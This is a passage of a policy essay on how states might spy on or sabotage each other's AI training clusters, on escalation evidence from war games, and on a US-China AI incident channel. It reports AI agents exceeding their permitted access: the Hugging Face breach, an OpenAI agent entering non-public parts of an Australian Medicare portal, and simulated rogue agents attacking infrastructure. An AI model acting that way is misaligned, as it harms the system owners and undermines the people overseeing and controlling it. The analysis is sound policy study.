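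Supporters of MAIM could answer that a doctrine accepted by both sides would also make victims calmer. If each government expected the other to have such access, it might treat a discovery as routine and just remove the intruders. But the doctrine could reassure governments only after they had accepted it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that intelligence services will spy on AI projects whatever scholars recommend. Governments are unlikely to stop this spying, so they may have to decide how to make it less dangerous.

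Small acts of sabotage may also not be recognized as warnings. Delaney suggests that a state could start with minor attacks to show where its red lines are and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope that a gradual series of interventions would communicate rising discomfort. But engineers could easily mistake minor interference with a training job for an ordinary fault, replace a few chips and restart the job. The saboteur would then have to do something more obvious or announce what it did. By announcing it, the saboteur would lose its access and make it harder for the victim not to respond.

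The risk of escalation depends partly on the kind of access. Spies who can only read progress reports gain most of the reassurance without being able to damage the model. But under MAIM, a state also wants the ability to interfere, and spies who do not want that ability often gain it anyway.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while the United States keeps spying to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI. This would avoid the provocation of a sabotage doctrine, but a promise does not change what an intruder in the network can do, and Mazarr thinks there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem alone. He therefore emphasizes resilience most, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and keep working. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,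 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict.

Under the decision rule, resilience could make a first strike less likely. Suppose clean backups and spare computing reduced the loss from sabotage by 60 per cent. If the loss fell from 10 to 4, the simple threshold for striking first would rise from a 20 per cent chance of sabotage to 50 per cent, and a government that put the chance at 46 per cent would hold back. For a government that began with a loss of 50, the threshold would rise from 4 to 10 per cent. That would be just enough to prevent a strike on the calm-year estimate of 9.5 per cent, but not enough to prevent one in a crisis.

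Mazarr's idea of resilience also includes hiding AI facilities and spreading them out. These measures would make sabotage harder but also make it harder for a rival to see that a project was harmless. Backup copies of a model do not have that drawback, because a company can keep them without concealing what it is training.

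## What case data, experiments and war games show

There is no confirmed case of a state sabotaging AI training, so the evidence on whether intrusions escalate concerns other targets. It consists of records of past cyber incidents, surveys of the public, and war games in which players manage an invented crisis. The records are reassuring, but nearly all come from periods when the states involved were not close to war.

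### Records of past incidents

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collect publicly known cyber incidents between pairs of rival states. Their first dataset lists about 110 incidents from 2001 to 2011, involving only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals. In later work with Benjamin Jensen, they studied how victims responded. Rivals tended to respond only to minor incidents, usually in kind, and mostly wanted to stop the intrusion rather than gain an advantage.

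In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Jason Healey and Robert Jervis (2020) call this perhaps the most comprehensive quantitative study of cyber incidents. They add that no state has answered another state's cyber attack with physical force, even when the attack came close to counting as an armed attack. In *Cyberspace and Instability*, Chesney, Shires and Smeets (2023) describe an academic consensus that states mainly keep their cyber operations below the threshold of armed conflict.

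A record without a single escalation still leaves room for a rare disaster. If none of n independent incidents led to the use of force, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about

3 ÷ n

For 110 incidents, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.7 per cent, or about one in 37. Many of the incidents involve the same few rivals, so the cases are not independent and the real limit is higher. There are no cases of state sabotage of AI training to count, so the formula gives no limit for it.

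The datasets also contain only incidents that somebody made public. Omitting intrusions that the victim never discovered matters little, since they could not have provoked a response. Omitting retaliation matters more, because Healey and Jervis allow that some victims may have responded covertly, in which case states have been less restrained than they appear. The public record is probably less complete for AI companies, most of which have had no duty to report security incidents.

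Stuxnet is the nearest precedent for sabotaging a project that could change the balance of power. Iran did not use force after the United States and Israel damaged its centrifuges. Iranian hackers later attacked US banks, though nobody has proved that this was retaliation. The case suggests that a state can tolerate sabotage of a programme it values highly. But Iran was far weaker than the two states that attacked it, and a nuclear weapon would not have let it dominate them. China or the United States could respond much more forcefully, and might believe it had lost more.

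### Why states have held back

Erica Lonergan (then publishing as Erica Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan attribute the lack of escalation to the way cyber operations work. According to Healey and Jervis, they argue that hackers may not have the right tools ready when a crisis suddenly begins, and that the effects of an attack are uncertain and often small. An attack also shows the victim which weakness to repair, and the victim has few physical responses that would seem appropriate.

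These reasons apply unevenly to AI infrastructure. A state that has been inside a rival's training cluster for months may already have its tools in place, but it would still be unsure what sabotage would achieve. Sabotage would also reveal the weakness it exploited, which matters to a state that expects to need that weakness again, but much less to one that thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent lead. A government that wanted to respond in kind to the sabotage of a data centre would have an obvious target in the other state's data centres, although bombing one in peacetime would go far beyond anything on record.

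Joshua Rovner puts more weight on leaders' attitudes, arguing that states see hacking largely as a contest between intelligence services, which has different rules from a military one. Hacking also gives leaders who feel they must act an alternative to force. In June 2019, after Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down a US drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people. He let hackers disrupt Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently.

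Rovner's explanation fits the theft of AI research well, because spies have long stolen technology. It is less reassuring about sabotage, which a victim may not see as part of the intelligence contest.

### What surveys can and cannot measure

In a study published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans and found them far more reluctant to escalate after a cyber attack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same impact. They concluded that a firebreak, or sharp boundary, separates hacking from physical force and makes it harder for a conflict to spread from one to the other.

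If leaders share this attitude, hackers who burn out the equipment in a data centre would provoke a weaker response than a missile that did the same damage. The finding is less informative about espionage or a corrupted model. A bomb cannot copy model weights or bias a training run, so there is no physical attack with the same effects to compare them with.

People answering questions on their own may also behave differently from a cabinet that argues over a decision. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used both a survey experiment and a war game called SIGNAL to test whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was smaller in the game. Kreps and Schneider's firebreak might likewise be narrower or wider among people who have to play out a whole crisis.

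### A war game about nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a contested region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

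The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that could reach the neighbour's nuclear command system. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against theirs. Teams in the third were in both positions, and teams in the fourth were in neither. The briefing said that the weapon would probably work, would stop the other side from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and would be fairly covert.

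| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the weapon, faced no threat | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and faced the same threat | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Faced the threat without having the weapon | 28% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0% |
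| Neither | 28% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent of all teams used them, and all of those teams had the cyber weapon.

Schneider and colleagues found little sign that a state would strike early if it thought hackers could disable its missiles, a common fear they had set out to test. Among teams that faced this threat without having the weapon themselves, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the threat had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own missiles would launch.

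Other teams reacted to the threat more dangerously. They gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the decision, so that a cyber attack could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour's only successful attack was on the command system.

The teams with the cyber weapon tended to trust it too much. Players tended to exaggerate their own capabilities and play down the neighbour's, although the briefings described the weapon and the threat in almost identical language. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with attacks by other forces, and four did not include it.

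In this game, the state with the access took the greater risks, whereas most accounts of how an intrusion could escalate begin with a frightened victim. Players who could sabotage a rival's project used their access, and many planned further attacks around it. This conflicts with what supporters of the MAIM thesis expect, which is that a government will wait more patiently if it knows it can sabotage a rival's project.

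The parallel with AI infrastructure is imperfect, because sabotaging a training cluster would not prevent retaliation, which the cyber weapon was meant to do. Victims of such sabotage may also show less restraint than the players who were attacked. Those players held back partly because they were unsure they could rely on their nuclear forces, but a government with hackers in its training cluster can still rely on its missiles.

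Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the weapon stronger than real ones are likely to be. They thought such a weapon plausible only against a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that a network's structure determines whether a cyber attack on it is feasible, and that highly centralised hubs can give a state reasons to escalate deliberately. A training cluster is centralised by design, so a saboteur might have better reason to expect an attack to work there than against a nuclear command network.

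The game also had no live opponent, so teams wrote a plan without seeing the neighbour's response. The results therefore show opening moves but not whether a crisis would have escalated. The differences between groups also rest on few decisions. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 29 teams, and the 21 per cent that used nuclear weapons were about six teams. Most players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 15 per cent called themselves cyber experts and 16 per cent nuclear experts.

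### Calm times and crises

Healey and Jervis argue that optimists and pessimists about cyber escalation describe different conditions. In relative peace, hacking relieves pressure by giving leaders an option that seldom kills anyone and is often temporary and covert, as it did for Trump in 2019.

Healey and Jervis expect the risk of escalation from cyber attacks to grow as tension rises. States compete over computer systems that are increasingly important to their economies, and one of those contests could spark a crisis. If crises become frequent, governments may try bolder cyber attacks, and victims may stop regarding them as a harmless alternative to force. In an acute crisis, cyber attacks make escalation more likely instead of helping states avoid it, a reversal that Healey and Jervis call the escalation inversion. Militaries believe that cyber attacks work best by surprise, so a government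 that thinks war is likely anyway has a reason to use them early.

The evidence for the first part of this argument is much better than for the second, because states have avoided force after cyber attacks for decades. To show that the danger is growing, Healey and Jervis cite increasingly serious incidents and the growth of the US military's central cyber force from 25 people in 1998 to about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. But none of those incidents led to a physical attack, and a larger force may just do more spying. The inversion is mainly a prediction, since Healey and Jervis themselves describe the crises of recent decades as fairly mild.

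Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits part of the prediction. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before troops crossed the border. The attack came early and by surprise, but it did not cause the war, because Russia had already decided to invade.

The nuclear war game also partly supports the inversion. Teams that had the weapon and faced no threat used it almost twice as often in the severe scenario as in the mild one. Some teams held back in the mild scenario because they feared a similar attack, but hardly any did in the severe one. If governments behave like those teams, a state might hold access to a rival's cluster for years without using it, then use it within days of a crisis beginning.

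### Exercises about AI

In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, players respond to crises caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI). One common definition of AGI is an AI system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to sixteen players, chosen for their careers and knowledge, spend two hours on a crisis that develops over two turns. In the published runs, they acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

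*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from US intelligence that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

How much risk players would accept depended on what they thought AGI would bring. Those who believed that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. This belief also influenced how seriously players considered measures that could help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AGI's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

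This is the best available evidence that believing in a decisive lead makes people accept more danger, which is one step in the argument about preventive action. However, the players were discussing a rival's programme rather than an intruder in their own.

A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, began with a huge cyberattack on the United States that nobody could attribute. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of it in another *Infinite Potential* report. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

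A government that had already retaliated against China during that week would have attacked an innocent state. The players understood the problem and asked for a faster way to analyse AI models and trace attacks to them. They noted that much of the expertise needed is in private companies. They also wanted secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan prepared in advance for finding and shutting down compromised systems. The Hugging Face breach later showed that AI agents could carry out an intrusion without instructions, though on a far smaller scale.

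RAND has not yet used these exercises to measure how often players escalate. Smith and colleagues designed them to find out what officials would need to know and be able to do. They leave judgements about the best policy until each scenario has been run enough times. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations, but these two reports cover ten. Girven, writing for the centre, calls the field of AGI policy "still largely speculative".

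Players of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to develop advanced AI, have gone further. Teams usually represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The preventive path predicts such military action, but "sometimes" could mean a few games or many. Players who know the game is about an AI race may also expect something dramatic to happen.

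In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, ran an exercise with unusually senior players. It invited members of two committees of the US House of Representatives to defend American transport networks in a simulated 2027 crisis over Taiwan. Their opponent, which gave CSIS's *Red Kraken* its name, was an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

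Both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, half of them related to AI. The agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. It then targeted logistics software, and finally the data and AI systems that planners use to forecast demand and route cargo. It targeted these last systems to corrupt decisions about moving forces without having to stop the ports.

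The exercise shows how an attack on deployed AI could matter in a crisis. CSIS notes that even a short disruption could occupy leaders while they tried to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. That uncertainty could help the attacker. But the American players allocated defences, so the exercise did not test whether they would have retaliated. An agent trained on past Chinese operations is also likely to repeat them, and may be a poor guide to what Beijing would do if it feared losing an AI race.

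*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. These officials know how governments work, but a mistake in an exercise does not lose them an election or start a war. Leaders in a real crisis might therefore be more cautious, but they might also be angrier, more tired and under more pressure to act.

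A formal model gives a bleaker prediction than any of these exercises. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but the model predicts they will sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. The prediction depends on the rewards the model assigns to each choice.

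### Whether AI removes the limits on cyber attacks

Governments may have shown restraint because they are reluctant to answer a cyber attack with force, or because they have rarely suffered one serious enough to warrant it. If the second explanation accounts for much of the record, past restraint will be a poor guide to how governments respond once attacks become more damaging.

Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) supports the second explanation. He observes that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, meaning able to produce broad and lasting effects, but states have almost always used them for narrower, tactical purposes. He says this is because attackers could not confidently predict what an operation would do, had to work within complicated rules on classified information, and lacked enough experts to carry out sophisticated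 attacks on a large scale.

He thinks the shortage of experts has been the most important limit and the one that AI will ease most. AI agents can do work that once required a skilled team. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with human hackers in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* and concluded that the simpler tests had become too easy for the agents. They recommend testing agents against defenders who fight back. The Hugging Face breach is further evidence that expertise is becoming less scarce.

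Access to target networks may remain scarce even if hacking expertise becomes common. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States will struggle to expand its cyber operations against China because China filters cross-border traffic, imposes security rules on network operators and increasingly buys domestic technology. AI could speed up reconnaissance for each operation, but it can't guarantee a way into a well-isolated training cluster.

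AI may also be less useful for predicting the results of sabotage. More agents could introduce more errors into a rival's training job, but the saboteur would still need to know how those errors would affect the finished model, which engineers often can't predict even for their own systems. The effect of shutting down a cluster is easier to predict. A state that wanted a reliable effect might therefore choose this more visible form of sabotage, which the victim would be less likely to mistake for a fault or ignore.

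## Incident channels, notification and declared limits

A government that finds a rival's hackers in a training cluster could ask the rival what happened. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel through which either could also warn the other about a serious AI incident without being asked. Before an incident, governments can try to prevent misunderstandings by declaring some targets off limits or announcing how they would respond to an attack.

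### What a message can change

A message helps most when the victim suspects the wrong culprit and the sender knows who was responsible. It can also limit the damage, since an operator whose AI agents have escaped can stop them and tell the victim which accounts and machines they used.

An incident channel helps less when the victim wants to know whether a government ordered the intrusion. A government would deny ordering it whether its spies had been caught or one of its companies had lost control of an AI agent, so the denial is nearly worthless as evidence.

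Logs can make an explanation more credible. If the sender gives the times of the agents' actions and the passwords they took, the victim can check these against its own records, which the sender never controlled. But a guilty state could supply accurate details too, since its hackers know what they did. Matching logs therefore show that the sender has found the right machines, but not whether somebody ordered the intrusion.

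Prompt notification is harder for a guilty state to imitate. A state has little reason to report its own spies before the victim notices them, because it would lose their access. An outside witness can also help, though a rival may distrust one from the country that sent the notice. The operator can limit what the witness sees, as OpenAI did when it asked its reviewers to examine only one week of the Hugging Face breach.

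Bayes' rule shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival government ordered an intrusion. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| What the victim receives | Probability if the government ordered it | Probability if it did not | New estimate that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial after the accusation | 0.95 | 1 | 59% |
| Notice within a week, with matching logs | 0.05 | 0.5 | 13% |
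| No notice within a week, when half of innocent operators would have sent one | 0.95 | 0.5 | 74% |
| No notice within a week, when a tenth of innocent operators would have sent one | 0.95 | 0.9 | 61% |

The last two rows show a risk that comes with any channel. Once governments expect prompt notice, they may treat silence as a sign of guilt. That would be a mistake as long as AI companies often take months to discover what their agents have done. Guilty states might also learn to send false notices. If they did so a fifth of the time, a prompt notice would lower the estimate only to 38 per cent.

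Asking about an intruder also has a drawback, because it reveals that the victim has found one. The victim then loses the chance to watch quietly and learn what the intruder wants. Its security staff may therefore want to delay the question while its diplomats want to ask at once.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Woodside, California, in 2023. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to people who attended, the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical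 and turned to US export controls. In November 2024, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Interest revived in 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) dates the decision to start a new dialogue to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Trade negotiators worked out the arrangement between 20 and 23 September, in talks led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng.

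The two governments published nearly identical accounts after Xi's visit to Washington, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese State Council called it AI and said the exchange would be in November. Some reports described that meeting as the first, but China's commerce ministry said a first session had taken place during the September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

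The two governments also differed publicly on how far their cooperation should go. Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was not looking to "open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against a drift towards global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, however, called the dialogue a pathway for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two countries can still exchange warnings, but these differences make a broader agreement unlikely.

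The trade officials in charge of the dialogue have met often and have their leaders' confidence. But the connection to trade could make the channel fragile, because a government that suspends trade talks might also stop answering AI warnings. Days before the leaders met again in November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. At the September summit in Washington, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which might offer a second route.

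#### Which incidents would count

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also described a direct channel for either government to promptly report a serious incident involving its own models.

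That description covers an AI agent that escapes from an American or Chinese company. It does not clearly cover human spies in a rival's training cluster, because the state that sent them has no accident to report. A victim might use the channel to ask a question, but the published texts do not establish a duty to answer.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly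 reach both countries' leaders.

A low threshold is better for correcting mistaken attributions, because an intrusion can frighten its victim long before it does any harm. The Hugging Face breach would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. But if companies have dozens of minor incidents a year, officials may stop reading the warnings closely. Technical staff could exchange routine notices and involve political leaders only when an incident affects a military or critical system.

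Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents to them, since they can't pass on information they don't have. US agencies issued guidance on control incidents in October, but it is voluntary.

#### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's summary of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own.

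The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements. But according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Xi's public remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but much less specific. Even if the agreement is firm, it would not stop a person from ordering retaliation against the wrong state.

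Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report or what either side should do after an alert. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting did not answer these questions. The governments may have settled some of them privately, and they have good reason to keep a contact list secret. A secret reporting threshold is more of a problem, because companies cannot know which incidents to report quickly unless somebody tells them.

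### Late notice in the Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that provides figures on the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records of individual patients or clients.

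At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it made the discovery. A duty to report promptly after discovery would have shortened only the second delay. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report certain critical safety incidents. To shorten the first delay, a company has to monitor its agents better.

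The Australian government said publicly that an OpenAI agent had breached the portal. Australia is a close ally of the United States and had little reason to suspect that the US government had sent the agent, so the dispute could remain about the company's conduct and delay.

Suppose instead that an American company's agent had entered a Chinese government system during a dispute over Taiwan, and that Chinese investigators had found it after 30 days and traced it to the company, which works with the US military. If the American notice arrived on day 84, Chinese officials would have had 54 days to settle on another explanation, perhaps while searching the rest of their networks and preparing a response. They might also suspect that the Americans, knowing China had found the agent, had admitted to an accident only for that reason.

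If the notice arrived on day 2, Chinese officials would learn about the intrusion and its innocent explanation at the same time. They could check the American logs against their own while both were fresh. They could not be certain the intrusion was an accident, but it would be strange for a spy agency to expose its own operation so quickly.

Notifying a rival promptly would take more steps than notifying an ally. In the Australian case, the company could tell the victim's government itself. A Chinese ministry might suspect that a direct message from an American AI company was a trick, so the company would probably have to go through the US government. Officials would then need to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. They might also hesitate because an honest notice would reveal the weakness the agent had used, which American spies might be using elsewhere in China.

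The message then has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and the alert reached President Yeltsin as a possible missile attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. Similarly, a warning about AI infrastructure sent to a trade ministry will not help if the investigators work for a security ministry that learns of it a week later.

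### The record of earlier channels and promises

In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to set up three communication links for cybersecurity. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. Officials could ask about worrying incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had set up in the 1980s to exchange notices about missiles. A direct telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

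The best-known use of these links came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration used the nuclear centres to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election. According to the Washington Post, Russia acknowledged the message the next day but replied only after the election, with a denial. The channel delivered a clear message to the right government, but it could not settle a dispute in which one side had reason to deceive the other. It has better prospects after a genuine accident, but there seems to be no public example of such use.

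China's record with military hotlines is worse. After a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders may want to agree on a position before they speak, or may refuse to talk in protest. In either case, the AI channel might go unanswered when it was most needed. A written notice with logs would be somewhat more robust than a telephone call because the recipient could study it without replying.

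#### The 2015 understanding on commercial theft

The 2015 understanding between Obama and Xi on commercial theft also set up regular talks between ministers and a hotline for disputes over requests for help with investigations. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in successful intrusions by Chinese groups it tracked, beginning in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye also credited Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and US action against them, including charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014.

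By November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the understanding's limits. Either China's restraint was temporary, or its hackers had become better at avoiding detection in the meantime. Relations had also worsened over trade. The episode suggests that a promise can support restraint while a state has other reasons to hold back, but the promise is unlikely to survive once those reasons disappear.

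A new promise that protected only companies' commercial secrets would cover little of what governments fear most, since a state could still copy model weights for military use.

#### UN contacts and norms

Since May 2024 the United Nations has run a global directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. More than a hundred countries have joined, and each can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, so engineers can reach each other without first going through an embassy. The directory would be useful to countries like Australia or Brazil, which may suffer an AI incident but have no part in the US-China channel. Participation is voluntary, and countries may decline to answer questions they receive.

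The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure has a weaker record. States endorsed it in 2015, and that December hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later attributed the attack to the military intelligence service of Russia, one of the countries that had drafted the norm. A norm does not help a victim prove who was responsible, but it lets the victim complain about a broken promise as well as a damaged system, which may help the victim gather support for sanctions.

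### Declaring AI infrastructure off limits

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. This would go further than an incident channel because it would establish what each expects of the other before an incident occurs. Two precedents for such limits had different results.

In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack. The list was so broad that it was hard to tell which attacks Biden cared about most. In July a Russian-speaking gang called REvil locked the computers of up to 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya. Russia arrested several of the gang's members in January 2022, apparently at Washington's request, but cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine.

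India and Pakistan agreed to a narrower limit in 1988. Neither may attack the other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, despite fighting in 1999 and 2025. An attack on a nuclear plant could spread radiation across the border, so each country has a strong interest of its own in honouring the agreement. Neither the United States nor China would suffer comparable harm from wrecking the other's training cluster.

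A similar list of AI sites would show a saboteur which clusters matter most. Governments would also be tempted to list military sites as civilian ones, and a rival that suspected this might reject the whole list. Supporters of the MAIM thesis would object more fundamentally, because putting clusters off limits would remove what they see as the deterrent to a bid for dominance.

The promise is also hard to word. A promise not to damage clusters would still allow hackers to enter one and prepare to damage it, so a victim that found them would be no less worried. A promise not to enter clusters would forbid espionage that neither side is likely to give up. Each intrusion discovered would then be a broken promise, which might make relations worse than if there had been no promise.

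A better limit might be a ban on leaving behind programs that can only corrupt or destroy. Intelligence services could keep spying without them, and investigators who found one would have much clearer evidence of a violation than an administrator's password provides. The ban would separate some preparation for sabotage from ordinary spying. States could still pre-position, however, because hackers with enough access can do damage using the owner's own tools, as Volt Typhoon's methods suggest.

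### Announcing responses in advance

A government can also act alone by saying how it would respond to the theft of model weights or the sabotage of a training run. The argument for clarity is that a rival cannot avoid a threshold it does not know exists, and so may escalate inadvertently. States have had decades to learn what intrusions others will tolerate in embassies and military networks, but they have almost no shared experience with AI clusters. A clear statement could also reduce the pressure on leaders after an incident, because they would have a prepared response short of force.

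Vagueness has advantages too. If a government says it will retaliate for sabotage that delays a model by three months, a rival may feel free to cause delays of two. A precise threat can also force the government that makes it to choose between carrying it out and losing credibility. President Obama said in August 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line for him. When Syrian forces used them a year later, he did not carry out a strike, and critics said he had damaged American credibility. Syria did agree to surrender its declared chemical weapons, so the threat may still have achieved something.

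NATO is deliberately vague about which cyber attacks would trigger collective defence. Since 2014 its members have said that a cyber attack could do so, and that they would decide case by case. This vagueness may work for attacks with obvious effects, such as a power cut. It is less suitable for attacks on AI training, where the victim may be unsure that an attack took place and the attacker may not know how seriously the victim takes it.

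Theft and sabotage probably call for different announcements. A government that threatened force over stolen weights would not be believed, since states have long tolerated espionage and the thief would still have the model afterwards. It could more credibly threaten sanctions on any company that uses the stolen weights. For sabotage, it could say that it will judge an attack by its effects, whether it was carried out with a bomb or a computer program. That would warn a rival against physically damaging a data centre, but would leave unclear how the government would respond if the rival covertly corrupted a model.

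Announcing a response in advance also gives a third state an opportunity to provoke it with a false flag. The more automatic the retaliation, the more reliably the third state can trigger it by forging the right evidence. A government can reduce this danger by specifying which acts it considers unacceptable while leaving the timing and form of its response open. It could also say publicly that it will consult the accused state and finish its investigation before retaliating. This would give its leaders an excuse to wait when others were demanding action, though it might look weak.

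## Verification of AI development and its own security risks

Governments can use an incident channel to explain a single event, but not to find out what a rival is building. For that, they rely on what the rival publishes and on their own spies. Under a verification agreement, two states would agree on ways to check each other's statements or promises about AI development. Supporters argue that if a state could use these checks to learn what a rival was training, it would have less reason to break into the rival's clusters or to fear the worst.

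### Would states spy less?

The argument works only if the agreed methods supply what the spies were looking for. They could replace an intrusion meant to follow the progress of a training job, but not one meant to steal the weights, read users' messages or keep access for later sabotage.

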